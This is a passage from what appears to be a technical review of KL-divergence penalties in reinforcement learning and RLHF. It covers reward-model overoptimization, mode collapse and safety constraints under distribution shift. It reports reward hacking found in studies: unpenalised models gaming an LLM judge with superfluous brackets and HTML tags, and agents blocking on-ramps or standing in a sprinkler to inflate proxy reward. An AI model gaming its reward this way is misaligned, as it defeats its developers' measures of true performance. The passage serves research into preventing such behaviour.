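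*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) notes that in large training runs the policy can move far from the one that generated the samples. It describes recent methods that allow this. They calculate how much the log-probability of each sampled reply should change under a KL-penalised optimum, then train the policy to match that change.

Even a perfectly enforced limit on each update doesn't limit the total change. If each update can raise a token's probability by 20%, fifty updates can multiply it by about 9,100, raising it from 0.01% to 91%.

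### Resetting the reference

A KL penalty relative to a fixed reference does resist this kind of accumulation, so some developers loosen it by periodically copying the current policy into the reference. Zhang and colleagues do this so that the policy can move well away from its starting point while each stage of training remains under a KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* updates the reference gradually, using a moving average of the policy as it trains.

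Each reset brings the measured divergence back to zero. If every round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour by the same factor again, so n rounds at a coefficient β end at the same policy as one round at β/n. In the refund example with a β of 0.721, that factor is 4:

| Round | Deferral rate | Divergence from current reference (nats) | Divergence from original reference (nats) |
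|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.193 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.081 | 1.304 |

A developer who tracked only the divergence from the current reference would see it shrink in each round and miss that the total divergence from the original model kept growing. The developer could detect this drift by keeping the original model and measuring against it as well, which takes some extra computation. Separate experiments would be needed to determine whether the extra movement improves true performance or only the proxy reward.

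### Which developers keep the penalty

The KL penalty is still common in training on human preferences, where the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model. Lambert notes that the reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

Practice varies more in training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 followed the GRPO recipe, with k3 in the loss. DAPO dropped the penalty in 2025 to let the model change substantially and to save the memory a reference model uses. Prime-RL, an open training library, appears to have removed its KL loss entirely, according to *A Comedy of Estimators*. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when a program checks the answers, because the reward is then harder to exploit than a learned one, though a checker can still have gaps.

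The penalty can also be useful for stability alone. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on replies from policies up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilised it with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Training remained unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. At this β, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the exact optimum multiplies its odds by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty places almost no limit on how far the final policy favours correct answers.

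Closed laboratories mostly don't disclose whether they use a KL term, how they estimate it or how often they reset the reference. Even when developers publish β, readers can infer little about how tightly the penalty held the model to its reference unless the developers also give those details or report the final divergence from the original model.

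## Experiments on divergence penalties, reward hacking and loss of variety

Developers add a KL penalty to keep a policy in the region where its proxy reward is still accurate. To test whether the penalty works, experimenters need a measure of true performance that isn't used in training, and runs that differ only in the penalty. Comparing runs with and without the penalty shows whether it binds, and comparing runs with several coefficients shows how the policy responds to its strength. The question of whether the policy satisfies the constraint hardly arises, because a penalty sets no limit. Few experimenters have tested transfer.

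### True reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton set up the test that many later studies copied. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. This made true reward easy to measure, although the gold model only approximates what people want.

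As the policies moved away from their starting point, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward R then followed

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues chose its formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, a divergence of about 6 nats, and then checked it on up to 60,000 replies, or about 10 nats. According to the formulas, the gold reward is back at its starting level at 4 times the peak's divergence under best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

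The position of the peak depended on the reward model. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, while larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. Reinforcement learning also required far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. A divergence limit in nats that suits one method may therefore be much too loose or too tight for another.

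Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one and varied its coefficient, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty limited that distance but didn't produce a better policy at any given distance, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have worked equally well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and note that PPO's limit on each update already slows the policy's drift.

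The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward, and reports half the error of a quadratic fit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no law for its effect, so developers can't use their curves to decide in advance, from a dataset's size, how much divergence to allow.

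### Matching actions and matching situations

In those experiments, each episode was a single reply. An agent that takes many actions can stay close to its reference policy in each one and still reach a very different outcome than the reference policy would.

Suppose a controller decides 1,000 times whether to give a patient a small dose of insulin. Each dose lowers blood glucose by 1 unit, and each skipped dose raises it by 1. The trusted policy gives a dose half the time, and glucose ends more than 60 units too high in about 3% of cases. A new policy, trained partly to save money on insulin, gives a dose 45% of the time. It diverges from the trusted policy by only 0.005 nats per decision, but glucose ends more than 60 units too high in about 89% of cases.

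Another policy gives a dose 55% of the time when glucose is above target and 45% of the time when it is below. Its divergence per decision is about the same, yet it keeps glucose closer to the target than the trusted policy does. Because a penalty on action probabilities is about equal for the two changes, a coefficient large enough to prevent the harmful one also prevents the useful one.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares two policies by their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. It penalises the chi-squared divergence between them, which is the average of (new frequency ÷ old frequency − 1) over the new policy's visits. If the new policy makes a situation 1,000 times as common, each visit to it counts as 999 in the chi-squared average but only ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the KL divergence. For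 the final glucose levels in the example, the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000 for the policy that saves insulin and about 3 for the one that corrects glucose, while the KL divergences are 5.0 and 1.1 nats.

The chi-squared measure comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the trusted policy's behaviour, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations there. Then

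true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, true reward can't fall if χ² is below about 2.8. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a bound like this in general.

They tested the idea in five environments, each with a proxy that invites reward hacking:

- Traffic: a few self-driving cars earn reward for average speed, and can raise it by blocking a motorway's on-ramps. True reward is shorter commutes.
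- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- Glucose: the proxy gives too much weight to the price of insulin.
- Language model: a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward.
- Tomatoes: a robot earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

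| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
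| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The ordinary KL penalty on actions clearly binds. Every policy trained without it ended up far worse than the trusted policy, and none trained with it did. In the traffic task and the language model, policies trained with it improved somewhat on the trusted policy. In the glucose task it only prevented the damage, while training with the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The language model has no state-level results because each episode is a single reply, which makes the two kinds of penalty equivalent. They will differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

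The advantage of penalising states is less consistent than it appears in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalising the states alone. With chi-squared, this gave −2.18 in the traffic environment, worse than either penalty on actions, but it gave the best results in the pandemic environment. They also chose each coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a developer couldn't measure. Their sweep over coefficients partly addresses this problem and also answers the response question. The chi-squared and state-level penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, so a developer who had to guess would be more likely to pick a good one.

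All of these penalties need a reference policy worth staying near. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) considers the case where there isn't one. People compare the trained policy's behaviour with the reference's, and the method learns a correction to the proxy reward from their answers. The reference is used only for comparison, so the trained policy can end up far from it. This is a different remedy for reward hacking, and the paper answers none of the four questions about a divergence constraint.

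### The quality of the reward signal

If the penalty works by keeping the policy away from the proxy's mistakes, it should matter less when the proxy makes fewer of them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by changing the proxy, a reward model. They first trained it in the usual way, then looked for its overestimates by drawing 64 replies to a prompt and taking the one it scored highest. Further training lowered the scores of these replies relative to ordinary ones, while still requiring the model to predict people's recorded preferences. The resulting pessimistic reward model gives high scores only where the data support them.

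The experiments used PPO to train 1-billion-parameter models to summarise posts, and a larger language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. The KL penalty binds with both reward models tested. Removing it cut the win rate from 40.2% to 7.2% with the ordinary reward model but raised it from 36.0% to 40.8% with the pessimistic one.

The best result without a penalty is only 0.6 points above the best with one, so the experiment doesn't show that pessimism produces better summaries. It does show that divergence alone is a poor warning sign, because the successful unpenalised policy was 114 nats from its reference, compared with about 9 for the ordinary penalised one. A policy can also behave badly while staying fairly close to its reference, as the Mixtral teacher did when it fell silent on a 20-nat budget.

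Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the reward unchanged but alter how the policy learns from it. Their method penalises the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy reward changes with the network's parameters. They argue that hacked outputs often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change in the output loses most of the reward. True reward rarely drops so sharply, so a policy that avoids steep regions should stay where the proxy is accurate. Their proof covers continuous actions rather than text, and they acknowledge that the method does not protect against undeserved reward that stays high across a broad range of outputs.

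They compared three kinds of reward. A learned reward model scored replies to instructions. On school mathematics problems, either a program checked the answer or a small language model judged it, with the correct answer in front of it. The table shows win rates for the instructions and true accuracy for the mathematics:

| Reward in training | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
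|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The two 1.5B rows for mathematics give the clearest comparison because the task and the model are the same. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty made almost no difference. When a language model judged them, training reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and raised it to 55.5% with the penalty. Unpenalised models had learned to get high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. For the 0.5B model with a program checking the answers, the penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points. The penalty's effect differs so much between rewards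 that a general verdict on whether KL penalties bind would mean little.

Ackermann and colleagues' results also qualify the finding that a KL penalty is equivalent to stopping early. In their experiments with instructions, they used win rates during training to decide when to stop runs early, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. One possible reason is that they made only one update from each batch, so they lacked the restraint that PPO's update limit provided in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

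### Measured effects of resetting the reference

In theory, resetting the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether trained policies follow this theory. They trained models to summarise posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare the results with reference summaries:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
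|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1B model, no penalty coefficient tested with a fixed reference matched the results of the resets. The trained policies therefore fail this response test, since a weaker penalty should have had the same effect as the resets. The extra movement improved the true reward as well as the proxy.

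Their explanation is that the gradient shrinks late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, and that the policy by then has reached a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. In a run with the 1B model, the reward model's errors did fall as the gradient shrank. But resets need many more training steps, and on the instruction-following task they did no better than a fixed reference for the two larger models (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%). A gain of 16 points therefore may not occur elsewhere.

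### Why the best penalised policy can lack variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a KL penalty may leave a policy with very few distinct answers even when the reward is perfect. *MIRO* (2025) summarises this result as a proof that, under common settings, the target distribution itself concentrates on single high-reward regions, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL.

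The exponential tilt shows how this happens. The optimum multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(difference in reward/β). Suppose the reference gives two good answers equally often, one earns 1 and the other 0.95, and β is 0.01. The odds change by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so the optimum gives the better answer 99.3% of the time. Answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions, so a correct solution that makes up only 1% of the reference's correct answers stays at 1%.

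Reversing the direction of the penalty only weakens the effect. In the example, penalizing the divergence of the reference from the policy raises the 0.95 answer's share of the output from 0.7% to 9%. The higher-scoring answer still has 91%, even though the difference in reward may be no more than noise in the reward model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero if the reference policy does. Both conclusions are correct, because an answer can have a probability above zero, such as one in a million, and still be so rare that users who want varied answers would almost never see it.

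Training can lose variety that the optimal policy would keep. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, identify sampling noise as one cause. Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 50%, and a noisy update shifts the split to 60/40, favouring either one at random. Each answer's expected probability is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever answer is favoured. These losses accumulate over repeated updates. The paper proposes a conditional KL penalty, which restrains changes in the mix of correct answers and leaves the policy freer to answer correctly more often.

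A weak penalty may also fail when the network can't represent the target. Dymetman considers a yes/no reward with a small β, where the target is close to the reference with all invalid outputs removed. If no setting of the network's parameters produces that distribution, the nearest policies with almost no invalid outputs may repeat a few safe answers. The prediction is qualitative, but it would fit the earlier text-generation runs in which a KL-penalised model mostly repeated two sentences.

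*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare good outcomes earn more. The paper argues that the KL term is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how closely the policy follows its reference.

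### Variety across penalty coefficients

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, published the most direct measurements in October 2026. They built problems with many correct solutions and programs that recognise which solution a model has found. Studies of entropy collapse track the spread of a model's tokens, which mere rewording can increase. Here variety is the probability that two correct answers to a problem use different solutions. It is 0 if the model always gives the same one, and 0.75 if it spreads its correct answers evenly over four.

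They trained a model with half a billion parameters at six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, with the untrained model as the reference. The two tasks with the sharpest contrast were PantryPlan, which asks for plans that satisfy constraints on ingredients, and MathIR, which asks for algebraic solutions and counts different routes to the same answer as different. They compared the penalty with replay, which stores one example of each solution found during training and keeps practising all of them equally:

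| Task | Training | Correct within eight attempts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 82.5% | 0.931 |
| | Replay | 79.7% | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| | Replay | 81.6% | 0.039 |

In PantryPlan, the penalty preserved the reference's variety of 0.91 and scored slightly higher than replay on correctness. In MathIR, it kept a little variety but left the model unable to solve most problems. Training without either method reduced variety to zero in both tasks, so the penalty binds. The policies also responded to the size of the penalty coefficient, β. Across the tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the reference's variety, a larger β preserved more of it but lowered the rate of correct answers. However, the losses in correctness in the table are relative to replay, not to an unpenalised run.

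The tilting formula suggests why the penalty lowers performance more on some tasks than on others. If a correct answer earns 1 and β is 0.3, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by 28. A reference that is right half the time can then reach 97%, but one that is right once in a thousand attempts can reach only 2.7%. A strong penalty therefore lowers performance only slightly when the reference is already competent and varied, but a lot when the model still has most of the task to learn.

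Loss of variety also affects much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 hard graph-colouring problems eight times each without an error, but its eight answers to a problem included only 1.16 different colourings on average. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used a KL penalty, so this result isn't evidence about the effect of KL penalties, but it shows that measuring accuracy alone can completely miss a loss of variety.

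A penalty may not even protect accuracy in long runs. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, also from October 2026, Huang, Xu and Li trained Qwen and Phi models on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy eventually dropped abruptly with every standard recipe they tried, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies, and prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent this loss once one strategy's advantage in reward is large enough relative to β. For example, if one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a β of 0.01 lets the optimal policy favour the better method by a factor of about 22,000. In their runs, the penalty did not bind the policy tightly enough to prevent this failure, since accuracy collapsed both with and without it. A larger β might have delayed the collapse, but with the loss of correctness seen in MathIR.

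## Constraints under distribution shift

Most experiments on divergence penalties test a policy in the kinds of situations it was trained on. A constraint that holds there can fail in deployment even if the policy stays the same. Suppose an agent breaks a rule whenever it is in one unusual kind of situation, and never otherwise. If that kind makes up 1% of situations in training and 30% in deployment, the agent's violation rate rises from 1% to 30%. Primal-dual training can't correct this, because it adjusts the penalty for violations only while training continues.

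### How far the violation rate can rise

Write t(s) for the frequency of situation s in training, u(s) for its frequency in use, and v(s) for the probability that the policy breaks the rule there. The violation rate in use is

Σ u(s)v(s) = Σ t(s)v(s) · u(s)/t(s) ≤ M Σ t(s)v(s),

where M is the largest value of u(s)/t(s) for any situation. The rate in use is therefore at most M times the rate in training. In the example, M is 30 and the rate rises by the full factor of 30, because every violation occurs in the situation that became more common. If the agent had broken the rule equally often everywhere, its rate would have stayed at 1%.

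A developer who expects M to reach 30 and wants at most 1% violations in use has to bring the violation rate in training down to 0.033%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 9,000 test situations with no violations.

If use includes any situation that never occurred in training, M is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the violation rate. But the rate still can't rise by more than the total variation distance between the mixes of situations in training and in use. In the example the distance is 0.29, which again allows a rise from 1% to 30%. If 5% of the situations in use are new and the others keep their old proportions, the rate rises by at most 5 percentage points.

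The ratio bound is much weaker for long episodes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula from earlier work in which the probability ratio for a whole episode is the product of the ratios for its steps. If a change in the environment makes each step of some sequence 5% more likely, a sequence of 100 steps becomes about 130 times as likely. Total variation distance grows more slowly. A change that moves at most 0.1% of the probability at each step moves at most 10% over 100 steps.

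### What can change

Wibowo and colleagues divide one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components, any of which can change: the starting state, the observation, the way the policy is put into practice, the dynamics (how the environment responds to an action) and the reward. Once a policy has stopped learning, changing the reward doesn't affect its constraint violations, but changing the constraint does, so the table lists the constraint instead of the reward. The examples use the refund agent.

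| What changes | Example | Does the ratio bound apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Hard claims become more common | Yes |
| Observations | A new scanner makes hard claims look routine | Only if "situation" includes what the agent sees, and M may then be very large |
| Policy in practice | The software takes the most probable action instead of sampling one | No, because v(s) changes |
| Dynamics | Customers start resubmitting rejected claims | Yes, but the ratios multiply over the episode |
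| Constraint | A new law requires a person to review every rejection | No, because the training rate was for a different rule |

The third change can eliminate some of a policy's behavior, even though it can look harmless. If a policy approves a certain kind of claim with probability 0.6 and defers with probability 0.4, software that always takes the most probable action never defers on those claims.

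Results for one kind of distribution shift transfer poorly to other kinds. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, both in published benchmarks and in their own experiments with three standard algorithms on a grid. None of the studies they selected for their review tested a change in observations or in how software carries out the policy. Anyone claiming that a method is "robust to distribution shift" therefore needs to say which kind of shift they mean.

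### A robustness theorem about reward

Maximum-entropy training offers some protection against changed dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine proved this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). In their setting, an adversary sees the policy and then picks the worst dynamics from a permitted set. The theorem gives a lower bound on the policy's entropy-regularised reward under those dynamics:

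worst-case value ≥ T · e^J.

Here T is the number of steps, and J is a maximum-entropy objective measured under the original dynamics. J averages the logarithm of the reward over the steps and adds the entropy of the agent's actions and the states that follow. The logarithms make the bound pessimistic when rewards are uneven. If the reward is 1 on half the steps and 0.01 on the other half, the average reward is about 0.5, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a reward of 0.1.

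How much this guarantees depends on the size of the permitted set. Eysenbach (2021), in a shorter article with the same title, explains that the set grows when training puts more weight on entropy and less on reward. The set also depends on the policy, so no single figure applies to every task. In the simplest case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the set contains every change that moves the expected next state by less than some distance ε. This covers a nudge or a slight misalignment, but a developer can't assume it covers a new kind of obstacle.

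The intuition is that a random policy learns to recover from disturbances, because its own actions create them during training, and that it also learns several ways of doing the task. In one test, a simulated robot had to push an object to a target after the experimenters added an obstacle that was absent in training. The ordinary policy always took the shortest path and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. In another test, a robot had to insert a peg while the experimenters moved the hole to make it fail. Both policies always succeeded when the hole moved by a centimetre or less. When it moved by up to 2 centimetres, the ordinary policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials. Eysenbach doesn't claim that the method outperforms algorithms designed for robustness.

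The theorem's guarantee covers reward, and a policy can keep its reward while breaking a constraint more often. Subtracting cost from the reward doesn't solve this. Suppose a robust guarantee keeps the reward minus twice the cost at 50 or more, and the constraint limits cost to 10. A policy that earns 70 at a cost of 10 satisfies both, but one that earns 90 at a cost of 20 satisfies the guarantee and breaks the constraint.

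### Keeping safe actions available

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study safety directly, asking whether an agent stays out of forbidden states when something disturbs its actions more than in training.

A policy that must stay safe can spread its probability only over safe actions, so if there are k of them, its entropy is at most ln k. On a grid with four possible moves, an agent in the open can reach 1.386 nats. Beside a cliff, where one move is forbidden, it can reach only 1.099. An entropy bonus therefore rewards the agent for staying away from the cliff, and a higher temperature makes it accept a longer route to do so. Far from the cliff, most actions are safe now and for several steps to come, so a random disturbance is less likely to be fatal.

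An agent usually has to learn during training which actions are safe, so developers penalise failure instead of forbidding it. A large enough penalty gives exactly the same policy as a prohibition when there is no entropy bonus. An entropy bonus makes the soft-optimal policy give every action some probability, so no finite penalty can match the prohibition exactly. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and deterministic dynamics, a large enough penalty still brings the policy as close as desired to the constrained optimum. They also prove that always taking the policy's most probable action is completely safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold.

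The penalty needed to keep an unsafe action rare rises with the temperature. Suppose three safe actions are equally good and a fourth, unsafe action scores 10 points lower. At a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal policy takes the unsafe action about once in 66,000 decisions. At a temperature of 5, it does so about once in 23. A developer who raises the temperature for robustness without raising the penalty can make the policy less safe.

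To test robustness, Massiani and colleagues trained SAC policies at several temperatures without action noise, then added noise and ran 100 episodes at each temperature. In one task, a pendulum starts upright, fails if it tips beyond 90 degrees, and earns reward for leaning towards an angle it can't hold. Policies trained at higher temperatures leaned less and withstood much stronger noise. A hopping robot also became more robust but hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

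This is the most relevant positive evidence for entropy as a safety measure, but the robustness is an experimental finding without a proof. The tests covered action noise, so results might differ with a heavier pendulum or a faulty sensor. The tested policies also took the most probable action at each step, so their actions had none of the randomness that the entropy bonus rewards.

### Violations before and after a new hazard

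Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, counted violations before and after a shift for three agents. Each agent crosses a 5×5 grid, reading its position as a sentence and choosing a direction. One cell is dangerous at first, and a second becomes dangerous after 100 rounds of training. One agent used safe and unsafe example routes to learn which moves to avoid, one had a handwritten rule, and one had no constraint. The first two received a fixed penalty for moves that their rule marked as dangerous.

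| Constraint | Violations per episode before | Violations per episode after | Safe arrivals before | Safe arrivals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.83 ± 0.48 | 1.52 ± 0.67 | 21% | 23% |
| Handwritten | 1.10 ± 0.60 | 1.86 ± 0.93 | 21% | 21% |
| None | 1.76 ± 1.12 | 2.59 ± 1.25 | 16% | 19% |

The ranges are standard deviations over ten trials. After the shift, the learned constraint's advantage over having none is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Its advantage over the handwritten rule is smaller than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Violations rose by about the same amount for all three agents (0.69, 0.76 and 0.83 per episode), so neither constraint did much to limit the effect of the new hazard.

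The agents also kept training after the shift, with new examples for the learned constraint and an updated handwritten rule. The results therefore show how well a constraint adapts, and a policy with fixed parameters could have done worse. None of the three came close to satisfying the constraint even before the shift, so this is a weak test of whether a policy that satisfies a constraint would still satisfy it afterward.

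Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same task. With the learned constraint, it had no violations before or after the shift, but it reached the goal in only 20% of cases. With the handwritten rule, it reached the goal in 90% of cases, with 0.08 violations per episode before the shift and 0.04 after. A violation count means little without the success rate, because an agent that doesn't move never enters a dangerous cell.

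### What adaptive methods must know in advance

Some methods keep adjusting to their surroundings after training. Their guarantees depend on what the designers know about the possible changes.

Meta reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds a cost limit that must hold the whole time the agent is learning the new task. In simulation, the method collects a near-optimal policy for each task in a representative set, plus one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On a new task, it starts with the cautious policy. It then runs a promising candidate in a growing share of episodes, and drops the candidate if the measured reward or cost differs too much from the prediction.

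At first, the method can run an untested candidate policy in only a small share of episodes. If the limit on average cost is 1.5, the cautious policy costs 0.5, and the candidate could cost as much as 100, that share is about 1%.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture used on the new task stays within the limit. The proof requires a simulator, a single policy that is safe on every possible task by some margin, and new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. In a 7×7 grid where random moves sometimes replaced the agent's own, every method they compared stayed safe on ten new tasks, and theirs lost about half as much reward while learning as the best alternative. They obtained the policy that was safe on every task by solving the task at the highest permitted noise level,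 50%. The guarantee would no longer apply if the real noise were 70%. The method handles variation that its designers have described in advance, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift to future work.

Adaptive shielding goes further, because it estimates the changed dynamics during use. A shield checks proposed actions before they take effect, like the overrides used for pendulums and quadrotors. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed one for robots whose mass, friction or gravity may differ from one episode to the next. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield works as follows:

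1. Fit a model of the current dynamics to recent movements.
2. Sample several actions from the policy and predict where each would lead.
3. Subtract a safety margin based on recent prediction errors.
4. Choose at random among the safest actions that remain acceptable, or take the least dangerous one if none do.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range that should contain a chosen share of future ones. If the range misses the actual error with probability δ, the theorem limits the average rate of unsafe steps to δ + e(1 − δ), where e accounts for steps on which the shield has no safe action to choose. With the experiment's δ of 2% and a safe action always available, the limit is 2% of steps, or 20 in an episode of 1,000. If e is 5%, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem doesn't give a value for e, and if e is 100%, the limit is also 100%.

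The physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests, where the robots also faced more obstacles. Across four tasks with two simulated robots, the shield combined with a safety term in training consistently balanced reward and violations well. Some competing methods also had few violations but earned much less reward, even though they received the true physical parameters as inputs. The shield increased running time by 5% to 45%, depending on the task. The results come from three training runs per method.

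Kwon and colleagues' shield avoids part of the problem with averages because it uses the robot's current state. But the designers have to know the formula for the cost, such as the distance to an obstacle, and the shield does not protect against hazards that the formula omits. They also have to supply data for the dynamics model, which here came from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

### Constraints that arrive after training

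Sometimes the constraint itself is new. A robot that learned from demonstrations to open a drawer may later have to avoid touching a wine glass beside the drawer. Violation rates from training don't apply to this constraint, because it didn't exist then.

In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) aim for the action distribution that diverges least from the trained policy while excluding prohibited actions. Rejection sampling is too slow when the policy rarely proposes a safe action. Moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one is fast, but it may produce a movement that the policy would never make and that fails at the task.

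CS-Pi combines the two. The robot's policy generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in stages. If the movement is unsafe, CS-Pi replaces it with the nearest safe one, adds noise in proportion to the distance between them, and runs the policy's refinement again. It repeats this until the policy itself produces a safe movement. With enough noise, a movement that originally passed a glass on the left can become one that passes it on the right.

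In a simulated task of moving objects on a shelf, CS-Pi succeeded without a collision in 81% of attempts, compared with 55% for moving to the nearest safe action and 32% for steering the refinement with a collision penalty. On a real robot arm, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 55% of attempts and the nearest-action method in 40%. These gains are large, but the real arm still failed or hit something in almost half of its attempts with CS-Pi. The method also needs a way to compute the nearest safe action, which in the real test depended on a vision system to locate the obstacles.

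### KL penalties and prompts outside the training task

For a language model, the situations are mostly prompts, and a KL penalty covers only the prompts sampled during training. A prompt that is never sampled adds nothing to the penalty, even if the model's answer to it changes completely. Training can easily change such answers, because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt.

The ratio bound applies to divergence as well as to violations. An average divergence of 0.1 nats over the training prompts allows 10 nats on a type of prompt that makes up 1% of them. If that type rises to 30% in use, the average can rise to 3 nats. The bound gives no limit for a type that was absent from training. Even a perfect reference policy wouldn't help with such prompts, since training never compares the model with it on them. This differs from the weakness in Cohen and colleagues' theorem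 on unprecedented events, which concerns a reference policy that imitates people imperfectly.

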